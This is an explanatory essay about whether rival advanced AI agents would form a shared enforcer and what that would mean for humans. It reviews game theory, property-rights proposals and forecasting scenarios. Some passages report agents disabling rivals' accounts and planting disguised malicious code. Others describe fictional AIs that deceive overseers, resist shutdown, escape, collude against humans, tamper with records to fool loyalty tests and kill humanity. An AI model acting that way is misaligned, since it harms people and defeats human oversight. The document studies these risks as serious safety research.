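# Would competing AI agents create a shared enforcer, and would humans benefit?

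## What the question asks

The Stockholm research institute SIPRI describes an AI agent as a system that can take a high-level goal, make its own plan, and use digital services and physical infrastructure to carry it out. Many people and companies now run such agents, and the goals they give them sometimes conflict. Since the 2000s, writers on AI have debated what much more capable agents would do if their goals conflicted. The agents might keep fighting, maintain order through reputation and reprisal, or come under a common authority that can punish any of them. These writers also disagree about what would happen to humans, who by then could be much weaker than the agents.

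Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a small version of the situation. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started three copies of one model and told each to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents came to treat one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out. In other runs, all but one agent gave up, the agents worked out that their orders conflicted and agreed to a truce, or the conflict never settled.

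Each agent had a routine job to finish, and no outside authority could hold the agents to a deal. Agents today have, in Anthropic's words, "no court to appeal to", so one that switched off its kill script had to trust the others to switch off theirs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

### The main terms

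A *shared enforcer* is an authority that several powerful agents accept, or cannot resist, and that can punish any of them for breaking common rules. A national government is one for the firms in its territory. Among AIs, the enforcer might be a council, an alliance or another AI. The closest older term is *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The terms overlap only in part. An AI that destroyed all its rivals would be a singleton but not a shared enforcer, because it would have no other AI to punish. A shared enforcer might also have authority over only one region's agents, or only over weapons, which would not make it a singleton.

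*Anarchy* means that no authority above the parties can police their agreements. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses the word this way to describe the usual condition of states. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) models a world in which everyone can seize and defend resources, and each party divides its effort between producing and fighting. Such a world can be stable, but only if extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum for survival. Otherwise it may lose its structure or turn into a hierarchy.

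Parties under anarchy can still maintain rules themselves through reputation, exclusion or reprisal, an arrangement called a *private order*. Dixit (2004), in *Lawlessness and Economics*, collects examples from places where the state's courts are weak or missing: long-term relationships, arbitration, social networks that spread word of cheats and punish them, and enforcers who work for pay. A paid enforcer strong enough to punish any of its clients is close to being a shared enforcer.

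A *commitment problem* arises when a deal that would benefit everyone fails because a party cannot guarantee that it will keep its word later. Suppose two evenly matched agents contest 100 servers, and a fight would wreck 20 of them. Each agent can expect 40 servers from fighting, so both should prefer an even split, which gives each 50. Now suppose one agent is growing and in a month would win a fight nine times out of ten. From then on, it could expect 72 servers from fighting and would have no reason to accept less. Its rival can foresee being left with at most 28, which is worse than the 40 it can expect from fighting today. The growing agent may promise to respect the even split, but nothing forces it to keep that promise. Even an offer of all 100 servers for the first month would not make up for a long future with 28.

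Fearon traces preventive war between states to a problem of this kind. When one side is growing stronger, there is still a bargain that both prefer to war, but war can become rational because they have no way to guarantee that bargain. An authority that could punish the stronger agent for reopening the deal would provide the guarantee, and this is the main reason to think rival AIs might want such an authority. They might also find ways to bind themselves directly, but Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a device that makes an agent's promises credible can also make its threats credible, and so help it extort others.

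A *weaker party* is a group that cannot defeat the main powers or punish them by itself. Here the term means humans facing far more capable AIs.

### Two separate questions

Whether AIs would create a shared enforcer and whether humans would be safe are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible. AIs could set up an enforcer to solve their own commitment problems, which may have nothing to do with humans, and its rules need not extend to humans. Bostrom allowed that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", and the same holds for shared enforcers.

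| | Humans keep their safety and property | Humans lose them |
|---|---|---|
| **A shared enforcer arises** | One set of rules covers AIs and humans, and an AI that robs a human faces punishment. | The enforcer punishes AIs for robbing one another and leaves them free to take from humans. |
| **No shared enforcer arises** | Rival AIs hold one another in check, and each has reasons to stay on good terms with humans. | Rival AIs fight over land, power plants and computers, and humans suffer the damage. |

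People most easily overlook the combination at the top right. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes AIs whose dealings with each other might meet the ideal of voluntary cooperation with checks and balances, but which act as an unchecked government towards humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly argue that two AIs can agree to respect each other's holdings without agreeing that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans.

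The columns of the table show how humans end up. Whether an enforcer *helps* them depends on a comparison between the rows, since it helps only if humans fare better under it than they would have among the same agents without one. A harsh enforcer could help if the alternative was a ruinous war, while a fairly mild one could fail to help if humans would otherwise have played rival AIs off against each other. An enforcer that expects to rule permanently may gain more from taxing its subjects steadily than from plundering them, like the ruler whom the economist Mancur Olson called a stationary bandit. But Bostrom notes that in a divided world people can emigrate from a badly run state and rivals can overtake it, and that a bad singleton would remove these protections.

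A single fact about AIs can also make a shared enforcer more likely but less likely to benefit humans. If AIs can inspect one another's workings and check that a partner is honest, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, they will find it easier to agree on common rules. Humans could not carry out the same checks, so this ability could also make it easier to leave them out.

### Routes to order

Order among powerful AIs could come about in five main ways, and some of them involve no shared enforcer.

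One agent may defeat the others. Bostrom describes an agency that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to stop others from catching up. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this outcome plausible but "a hard call". If the winner lets its rivals survive under its rules, it becomes a shared enforcer that they cannot resist. If it eliminates them, the only remaining question is whether humans would benefit.

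Rivals may instead agree on an authority, by treaty or a slower process. Bostrom suggests that support could build as the harms of disunity become clear, or after a catastrophe. He cites the League of Nations and the United Nations, which grew out of the world wars, as limited precedents. This is difficult because the parties must create something strong enough to punish any of them and then trust it not to take sides.

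AIs might get round that difficulty by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts from two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts. Merging saves those costs but creates the lasting problem of getting employees to serve the firm. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, checking its design during construction, and handing over everything they own. Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way. Minds that cannot merge could rewrite themselves to share a goal, but they might need a trusted third party to verify the change, and Dai noted that no third party is left once only two blocs remain.

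A full merger ends the rivalry between AIs, but they can also create an enforcer that polices them while they keep separate goals. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, includes both a merger and an enforcer. Early on, two AIs called Deep-1 and Agent-4 form a combined entity, in something like a corporate merger, so that neither can betray the other. The scenario also has a treaty enforcer, Consensus-1. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, Consensus-1 would limit Agent-4 to a quarter of the resources of space and Deep-2 (the renamed Deep-1) to half, with a robotic police force to back the limits.

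Order may also hold without any authority, as a private order or a balance of power. Bostrom imagined a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents follow it and can detect breaches, the holdouts gain by joining. Bostrom counted a world under such a code as a singleton, but in the terms used here it is a private order, because nobody has authority over the parties.

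Lastly, existing human states may remain the enforcer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one possible future after human-level AI in which progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and "current governments take all of this in their stride". Courts and police would then settle disputes between AI systems as they now do between companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* casts doubt on this, arguing that the costs of bargaining, monitoring and enforcement shape institutions, and that AI is likely to change all of these costs dramatically, perhaps faster than governments can adapt.

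Anthropic's coding agents followed several of these routes on a small scale. A lockout was a victory by one agent, while a truce created order without an authority. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents also asked a human to step in, which returned the matter to an existing authority.

### Whose goals the agents pursue

The coding agents clashed because of their instructions. Hammond and colleagues use the term *principal* for the person or group an agent acts for, and they stress that loyal agents can still conflict if their principals' interests diverge. For example, two perfectly obedient agents could clash because they work for hostile armies. Other writers consider AIs with goals that no human gave them. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, treats such AIs as strategic competitors of humanity, much like nations with incompatible aims.

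An enforcer's task depends on whether agents act for owners or pursue goals of their own. If they act for owners, courts can fine or imprison the owners, so existing law already covers much of the problem. The humans most at risk in this case are those who own no powerful agents. If agents pursue their own goals, punishing the company that built them may not deter them, and they may become more powerful than owners and non-owners alike. The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes several incidents in which agents working on assigned tasks coordinated in ways their developers had not approved.

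What counts as one agent also matters. Anyone with access to an AI's software can copy it, so a thousand running copies may amount to a single competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares treat any number of copies that work towards the same end as pieces of one AI. Competition here requires at least two sets of conflicting goals, which copies of the same model can have if they are given different orders.

At the end of 2026, agents write and test software, search for security flaws, trade assets and advise military commanders. Most take orders from only one organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, expects them to deal more and more with other agents, both unknown ones and those of partners, customers and suppliers. It warns of failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Anthropic still describes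 true multiagent systems, in which agents deal with each other as lasting peers, as in their infancy. Humans are not yet the weaker party, because people own the computers these agents run on and can usually cut off their access. The dispute is mostly about more capable successors that humans could no longer overrule.

### What historical comparison can show

Nobody has seen powerful AIs with different goals build an order among themselves, so much of the argument relies on human cases: how states formed, how merchants traded without courts, and what happened to peoples whom stronger powers left out of their treaties. These cases help identify mechanisms and the conditions under which they work. For example, Fearon's commitment problem requires only parties who would lose by fighting and who would later gain by breaking their word. It doesn't depend on human biology, and Hirshleifer applied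 a similar model of anarchy to animals as well as people. If the conditions hold among AIs, the mechanism should operate there too.

Human cases cannot show how often each outcome would occur among AIs, because AIs differ from people in relevant ways. Their owners can copy or repurpose them at will. Anthropic observes that for agents, passing on information takes about as much effort as acting on it, which undermines the usual reasons for meetings and specialised roles. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (University of Oxford, 2024), a lecture abstract, argues that rules are valuable to humans partly because humans have limited memory, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law.

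The historical record is also a poor sample. *What's So Private about Private Ordering?* (2011) observes that most works on private orders use a case to propose a hypothesis about the conditions that produced the order. These studies cover many orders that formed and few that failed to form, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Bostrom looks at a longer period, in which human organisation grew from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and extrapolates to a singleton, which he thinks more likely than not. But this trend comes from the history of a single species, and it does not show which of its causes would still operate among AIs.

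The conditions themselves are more useful, because we can check whether they hold among AI agents. Reputation, for instance, restrains a trader only if others can recognise a cheat the next time they meet. Among AIs, that may depend on whether an agent that cheats can come back as a new copy under another name.

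## The view that law among AIs would protect humans

Some writers expect law to keep humans safe even after AIs have become far more capable than them. The economist Robin Hanson compares humans in that future to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees abroad have few skills to sell and could not fight the local population, but if the country enforces property rights, they can live comfortably on their savings, even if they don't share the locals' values. Hanson expects the same for humans, provided that AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use with humans. An AI that robbed humans would then damage a system that AIs depend on.

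Law among AIs could come from a shared enforcer, such as courts and police with authority over every AI, or from a private order in which AIs punish one another's crimes directly. Writers who hold this view mostly assume that some form of this law would exist, often because AIs inherit it from human society, and focus on why AIs would let it keep covering humans.

### Why a majority rarely robs a minority

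*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers uploads, computer models of individual human brains that could hold jobs and copy themselves. Hanson expected the copies to multiply until wages fell dramatically, and asked what would stop them from seizing everyone else's property. Hanson answered that short people could kill all the tall people tonight if they coordinated, but they don't, because they know that blond people might be the victims next week and because many of them have tall friends. In a footnote, Hanson extended the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

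Fifteen years later, Hanson worked through the reasoning in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, with real retirees as the possible victims. Everyone else could agree to rob them, but the robbery would be hard to organise, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. Success would also make the next robbery easier to organise, and each robber would have to consider that they might be a victim later. The plan is harder still when the victims live and work among the rest. They hear about it early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other groups to rob instead. Many people who deal with them would also lose out if they were removed.

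If humans owned 1% of all wealth and the AIs seized it and divided it in proportion to what each already had, every AI would become about 1% richer. An AI would do better on average to refuse if the seizure also added more than a 1% chance that it would later lose everything. If humans owned 20%, an AI would gain on average at any added risk below 20%. This deterrent would therefore protect humans better if they owned a small share than a large one, as long as AIs saw the seizure as a precedent. Hanson offers no way to estimate the added risk.

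None of this requires AIs to care about people. The philosopher David Chalmers warned that powerful AIs with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that large societies prevent war and theft mainly through commitments and the monitoring of important acts, with little help from empathy or similarity. He argued that strangers only need to know what behaviour to expect from one another and be able to translate each other's languages.

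But the law would protect only what people own. The same post points out that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their keep. Humans could avoid that fate with modest savings and secure property rights. Hanson calculated that people with shares in the firms that lend to uploads could grow richer while their wages collapsed. People without savings would have nothing for the law to protect. For them Hanson suggested a tax on uploads to make revolt unnecessary, but not an especially heavy one, because a heavy tax might itself provoke a revolt.

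Hanson's argument depends on AIs living and trading among humans, gaining power gradually and lawfully, and sharing one legal system with humans. In his 1994 essay, he observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore advises against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property.

### Law as a promise to side with the victim

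Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI scientists, at first found Hanson's claim unlikely but later partly changed her mind. In her reconstruction, a group begins without law, and no member is stronger than all the others combined. The strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms, and the constant fighting harms everyone. Law ends the fighting when a very large group promises in advance to side with whoever is attacked. A strong member who attacks a weak one then faces the combined strength of the rest. Humans are safe as long as the members who hold most of the power keep that promise.

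Grace gives two reasons for its stability that should hold for agents of any kind. First, plotting is dangerous. Conspirators have to win over a majority before anyone reports them, and everyone they approach risks punishment just for keeping quiet. The more people they recruit, the more likely they are to be caught. Second, as Hanson argues, a robbery sets a precedent. After one succeeds, the survivors belong to a smaller group that has learned to rob its own members. Some may be confident of staying on the winning side, but the plot needs a majority, and the rest have good reason to refuse.

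Two further reasons may depend on human psychology. Most people would not rob the elderly even if they could do so safely, so the safety of the elderly is poor evidence for the power of law. Grace suggests that a better test is how societies treat people whom the majority would gladly rob, such as criminals or hated minorities. She thought law still protected these groups considerably, but said she had not looked into it extensively. People also tend to conform, which helps preserve whatever order exists but can speed up its collapse once enough people have changed sides. Grace could not say whether advanced AIs would conform more or less than humans.

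Her argument holds only if power is spread among many agents. Three AIs that are together more powerful than everyone else could organise a takeover far more easily than millions could. The number of powerless humans matters much less, because the powerful agents do the enforcing.

The view also depends on the boundary between AIs and humans staying blurred. A clear line would make it safer for AIs to plot against humans, because each AI could guess without asking that the others would side with AIs. It would also weaken the precedent set by robbing humans, because AIs could treat that as a special case if no equally clear line separated some AIs from others. Grace therefore favoured a wide range of AIs and human-machine mixtures, with trade and friendship between them. She thought giving AIs and humans separate legal systems would be a terrible choice.

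### Property as a focal point

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Assadi proposes that AIs should own property so that they have something to lose if property rights collapse. Under the proposal, future AIs with lasting goals could earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and hold land or shares.

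Assadi calls secure property a focal point, meaning an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. Alaska, for example, has roughly $1 trillion in privately and locally owned wealth. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war. Assadi grants that Americans care about Alaskans to some extent, but thinks they hold back mainly because seizing that wealth would destroy trust in property everywhere. Owners would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing.

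The main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of taking over industry and requisitioning crops from 1918 to 1921. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures were not the only cause.

Assadi also responds to the worry that respect for property is peculiar to humans. Hunter-gatherers typically compel good hunters to share their kills, and have sometimes murdered those who refused. If people lived that way for most of their history, modern property rights probably rest more on the logic of coordination than on instinct, and that logic could also apply to AIs.

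Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that Alaskans and Russian peasants were productive, and robbing them put other producers at risk. If humans one day produce nothing, AIs could rob only those who don't work, and no working AI would need to feel threatened. Assadi replied that working AIs will eventually become idle owners themselves. Suppose three generations of AIs work side by side, each more capable than the last. The oldest can expect to become obsolete while still owning what it has earned, so it has reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob the unproductive.

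That reply assumes that AIs keep improving and that older ones cannot upgrade themselves. Filan imagined a top group of AIs that did 60% of all work and did not fear becoming obsolete. Assadi answered that if this group robbed humans, the AIs doing the other 40% might strike or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the top group, unlike human conquerors, could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of itself on their computers. Assadi thought that the victims might destroy those computers first, and that an economy might always need small, cheap AIs for repetitive work. Human safety would then depend on whether the weaker AIs could do real damage, which both men treated as an open question.

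### Three rival focal points

AIs would preserve existing property rights only if they had no better rule to switch to. Assadi considers three alternatives.

Assadi accepts that the argument would fail if a single superintelligent AI owned everything, because it would have no other AI to fear and no economy to preserve. The reply is that one AI is unlikely to pull so far ahead of all the others.

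AIs that coordinate far better than humans might instead reserve property for themselves. Assadi answers that even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal, because they hide their real strength or cannot bind their future selves. AIs might build a joint enforcer to overcome this, but one party could plant a hidden flaw in it. A large gap in skill also does not always lead to robbery. Amazon organises people and money on a far larger scale than an ice cream seller on a beach, yet the seller's property is safe. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because both are subject to a state that could punish them, and it is disputed whether AIs would be.

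The third alternative is a rule that protects AIs simply because they are AIs, which is the clear line that Grace feared. Assadi argues that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that AIs and humans might form mixed alliances against other mixed alliances. Denying AIs all rights would make the line between AIs and humans more prominent. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate killings of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. Giving AIs property would therefore give them a stake in the law and remove the most obvious reason for them to unite against humans.

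Under the proposal, a company would not recover the cost of training an AI that keeps its wages. Assadi sees this as an advantage, because companies could profit only from AIs they had trained to hand over their earnings willingly, and so would work harder on aligning them. Filan objected that a company able to do that could presumably train its AIs to leave humans alone, which would make the property rights unnecessary. Assadi agreed that they would be unnecessary if the control were sure to last, but expected later generations of AIs to drift from the first generation's values. In that case, good training would protect humans early on and property rights would protect them later.

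### How much depends on a slow transition

Assadi expects AIs to join the economy gradually because their mix of abilities differs from that of humans. An AI can far surpass people at one task while failing at another that they find easy. AIs would therefore not go suddenly from being too weak to take part in human society to being too strong to benefit from it. During the transition, they would work alongside humans in organisations, acquire property and come to rely on human law. By the time human labour lost its value, AIs would be stuck with the legal system they had inherited. Assadi thinks AIs are more likely to rob humans if a separate and extremely powerful AI society suddenly encounters them, a view based partly on colonial history.

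The fastest route to such an encounter is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software at an accelerating pace without any new chips. Progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once each time the total research effort to date doubles, and slows down if it doubles less than once. Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that AI software has recently been above this threshold. But AIs in such an explosion would have to work with a fixed supply of chips and produce all their own data, so Assadi gives the explosion itself only a 5 to 10% chance.

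That estimate is a personal judgement from the start of 2026, and Assadi calls the available measurements of the doubling number extremely noisy. Even without an explosion, Assadi's argument could fail if AIs gained power faster than courts, contracts and mixed firms could absorb them.

### Peace through trade

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, also want AIs to have property, but they rely on trade between AIs and humans. Their article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begins with present law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If an AI has goals of its own, the company gains by shutting it down or retraining it. The AI can foresee this and gains by disabling the humans first. The article models the situation as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other, with these payoffs:

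| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, an AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had held back.

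A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be deleted would not help on its own either. It takes value from humans and gives it to AIs, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it once it became a burden. Salib and Goldstein propose enforceable contracts for ordinary purchases, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In their model, each completed sale is worth 3 to each side. A party that took the goods and refused to pay could gain 5 without a court but only 2 with one, so a court makes both sides prefer to complete the sale.

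Each sale gains a side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but sales can be repeated and an attack ends them for good. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001. Contracts need other rights to support them. If an AI had no property rights, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. If it had no tort rights, which let a victim sue for injury or damage, humans could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

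The result depends on how patient the parties are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of sales required. That is true only if the parties are extremely patient. If each side values every sale 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of sales is worth only 3,000, and attacking remains more profitable. Their numbers are illustrative, and trade that grew over time could restore the result. But the argument works only if future trade is worth more than everything an attacker could seize today.

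Even then, peace is not guaranteed. Trade becomes the best outcome for both sides, but a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein think law can help each side see what the other intends. They would rather grant the rights too early than too late, because if humans gave up some control while they could still dominate AIs, they would show that they meant to cooperate.

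For trade to continue in the long run, human work must stay valuable to AIs, which is possible even if AIs are better at every task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may be able to prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she could earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason. Trade breaks down if AIs run short of something that humans need to live. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

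Salib and Goldstein would also withhold some rights from AIs, including rights to privacy, to reproduce and to improve themselves, because these rights could let AIs stop needing humans. They suggest special duties for AIs too, such as disclosing what they use their computing power for. These restrictions and duties conflict with the advice of Hanson and Grace, who wanted the law to distinguish as little as possible between humans and AIs. Rules that apply only to AIs might slow their rise, but would also set them apart as a group that could unite.

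The two proposals for AI property have different weaknesses. Assadi told AXRP that humans in his version could live entirely on what they own, even if no AI wanted to hire them. His proposal requires many separate AIs that worry about one another. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, so their argument could work even if there were only one, but it fails in the long run if human labour becomes worthless. Neither proposal would restrain an AI that could easily defeat everyone else and needed nothing from them. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would kill humans whether or not they granted it rights.

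## The view that AIs would make an order for themselves and leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that powerful AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything humans own. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their 2025 book argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, they respond to the hope that law among AIs would protect humans. They grant for the sake of argument that several distinct AIs might enforce something like property rights among themselves, but doubt that this would keep humans safe.

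### A law with no place for humans

Legal systems don't automatically cover everyone who lives near them. Human law protects some animals and ecosystems, but only because people value them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people did not respect the property of dodos and, until fairly recently, often ignored that of people from other cultures.

Hanson and Assadi expect AIs to refrain from robbing humans because doing so would alarm other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he steals from his neighbours. Similarly, an AI could take from humans without giving other AIs reason to doubt that it keeps its agreements with them. Hanson expects the risk of later losing their own property to deter AIs, but if they all see humans as outside the rules, joining a seizure might add almost nothing to that risk.

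Farmers have never lived under laws that made hens the owners of their eggs, whereas AIs will start out under laws that recognize humans as the owners of nearly everything. The first AI to rob a human would break a rule that other AIs might rely on, and it could not be sure how they would react. The hen comparison shows that an order excluding humans could be stable once it existed, but not how AIs would get there from human law.

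AIs might create such an order by agreement, since those that could inspect one another's minds would not have to guess how the others would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs could redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Humans could not join such deals. If two AIs proposed to build a third that everyone could trust, people could not offer a sound design of their own or tell which designs would produce an AI that cheated them.

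In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that if AIs can settle their differences by something like merging, they will have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, and even less reason to use the same laws that protect humans. Hanson had recommended helping today's legal institutions survive into the age of AI. Dai thought this would probably be futile if AIs could coordinate so easily.

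Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that legal title can last without power behind it. They imagine a city whose founding law gives most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice make the city's big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power. They can predict this without knowing when the revolution would come or what government would follow it, because the original arrangement is so far from the actual balance of strength.

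People do sometimes respect the property of owners who could never defend it, such as a baby who inherits an estate. But babies have relatives, and everyone who upholds the rule was once a baby, whereas no resident of the city expects to become a mouse. The disagreement with Assadi is therefore partly about whether any AI can expect to end up in a position like that of humans. Assadi thought that many would, as newer models made them obsolete. Yudkowsky and Soares think the gap would be too wide for AIs to see humans as a precedent, because AIs would think so much faster that people would seem almost motionless to them.

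### Rivals who unite against outsiders

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects that AIs could take over the world "even while competing fiercely with each other". He argues that conquerors don't have to be at peace with one another, and in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) he describes two conquests that succeeded despite fighting among the Spanish. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and no legal authority for the expedition. Partway through, he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. In Peru, a civil war among the conquistadors interrupted Francisco Pizarro's conquest.

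Cortés won largely through local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. So even if humans and AIs form mixed alliances against other mixed alliances, as Assadi hopes, this may not protect humans, because the stronger partner can turn on the weaker one after they have won.

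The argument also applies to the later European powers, which often fought one another yet divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves with little fighting over the shares. A Native American leader who reasoned like Hanson might have expected to benefit from whatever laws kept the peace among Europeans, by signing treaties, finding allies and relying on the balance of power. That would have been a disastrous mistake, and people who expect law among AIs to protect humans may be making the same one.

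Slavery in the United States is a closer comparison, because it existed inside a society with firm property law. If anyone may steal, everyone has to spend heavily on protection, so nearly everyone gains from a ban on theft. But a dominant group can gain even more from a ban that still lets it take the labour and property of a particular minority. This arrangement can last if the dominant group has enough force to impose it and a clear marker shows who belongs to which group. Because race was such a marker, white Americans could support slavery with little fear of being enslaved next, so the precedent that Hanson relies on did not deter them.

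These comparisons come from people who already hold the view, and Kokotajlo said that the conquests don't prove anything about AI. The comparisons do show that rivalry among the strong, or even a working legal system, is not enough to protect outsiders. The comparison with slavery may also understate the danger, because slaveholders needed the labor of the people they enslaved, while AIs that could do everything themselves would have no such reason to keep humans alive.

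### Two worked scenarios

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation that has published two scenarios in which AIs make a deal of this kind. Both are fictional, so they show how the steps could fit together but are not evidence that events would go that way.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, and compares its task to predicting a third world war. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, the American company OpenBrain keeps using an AI, Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against the company. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. In 2028 the leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, realises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same given the chance. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, but they agree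 to support each other's interests against the humans.

The AIs persuade their countries' militaries that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm themselves heavily. In 2029 the AIs propose to end the arms race by replacing themselves with a new AI, Consensus-1, supposedly designed to want both countries to flourish. It will actually pursue a compromise between the goals of the two AIs, which prefer this to fighting each other.

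The replacement happens in stages, so neither side has to trust the other. If one side backs out when the work is 30% complete, it must fight the 30% of its own computers that already run Consensus-1, as well as all of its opponent's computers. Once Consensus-1 runs on most computers, it also hunts down any data centres that either side has hidden. Backing out is least risky at the start, when few of a side's own computers would turn against it, so the method works best between parties that already want to avoid a war.

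In late 2029, humans briefly live in luxury, with a generous basic income, cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. As factories and solar panels spread, people become an obstacle, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It keeps scans of their brains for study or possible revival.

These deaths follow from the goals that *AI 2027* gives its AIs. Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects, and no other party to the deal represents humans. It is also not obvious why Agent-5 would share the future with a weaker rival when it might soon be able to win outright. DeepCent-2 is only slightly superhuman in early 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond the best human experts in every field by the middle of that year.

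The 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project reuses several of the same characters, but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors and has Agent-4 resist shutdown. Agent-4 escapes and persuades over a dozen governments, all fearful of American dominance, to run it. Its ally Deep-2 gains great influence over the Chinese government and controls many of China's weapons. The third AI, Elara-3, belongs to an American company and really is loyal to the people it works for.

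Agent-4 and Deep-2 would like to take over the world, but estimate only a 10% chance of success. That chance would shrink if they waited, because Elara-3 is improving faster than they are, so in December 2027 they offer it a settlement. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it wants to avoid the deaths and prefers a smaller, certain share to the risk of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 use this to get more than their strength alone would get them. Deep-2 receives half of space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 holds the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 also keeps Earth, which the other two care little about.

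The three AIs then design Consensus-1 to enforce two agreements. The public one is an arms control treaty that first bans AI research and development and later limits its speed. The other is the division of space, which only the highest levels of the US government know about. To work, Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough new chips that can run nothing else. Meanwhile, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and accept stifling surveillance.

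Both stories call the new AI Consensus-1, but it is a shared enforcer only in the later one, where three AIs with separate goals continue to exist under its authority. In *AI 2027* it replaces its makers, so it is a singleton.

Humans also do far better in the later story. They keep Earth, settle a quarter of space and receive a worldwide basic income. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 never tell the governments that host them about the division of space. Elara-3 later helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, and countries join a world government led by the United States. The people whose AI took part in the bargaining gain the most.

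The argument from inspection therefore has a gap. Humans who can't check an enforcer's design could still be safe if they had a trustworthy AI that could check it for them, but it would be hard to know which AI to trust. Earlier in the story, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for hidden disloyalty. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against humans, but Agent-4 has tampered with its records and raises enough suspicion about Elara-3 that human scientists find the results ambiguous.

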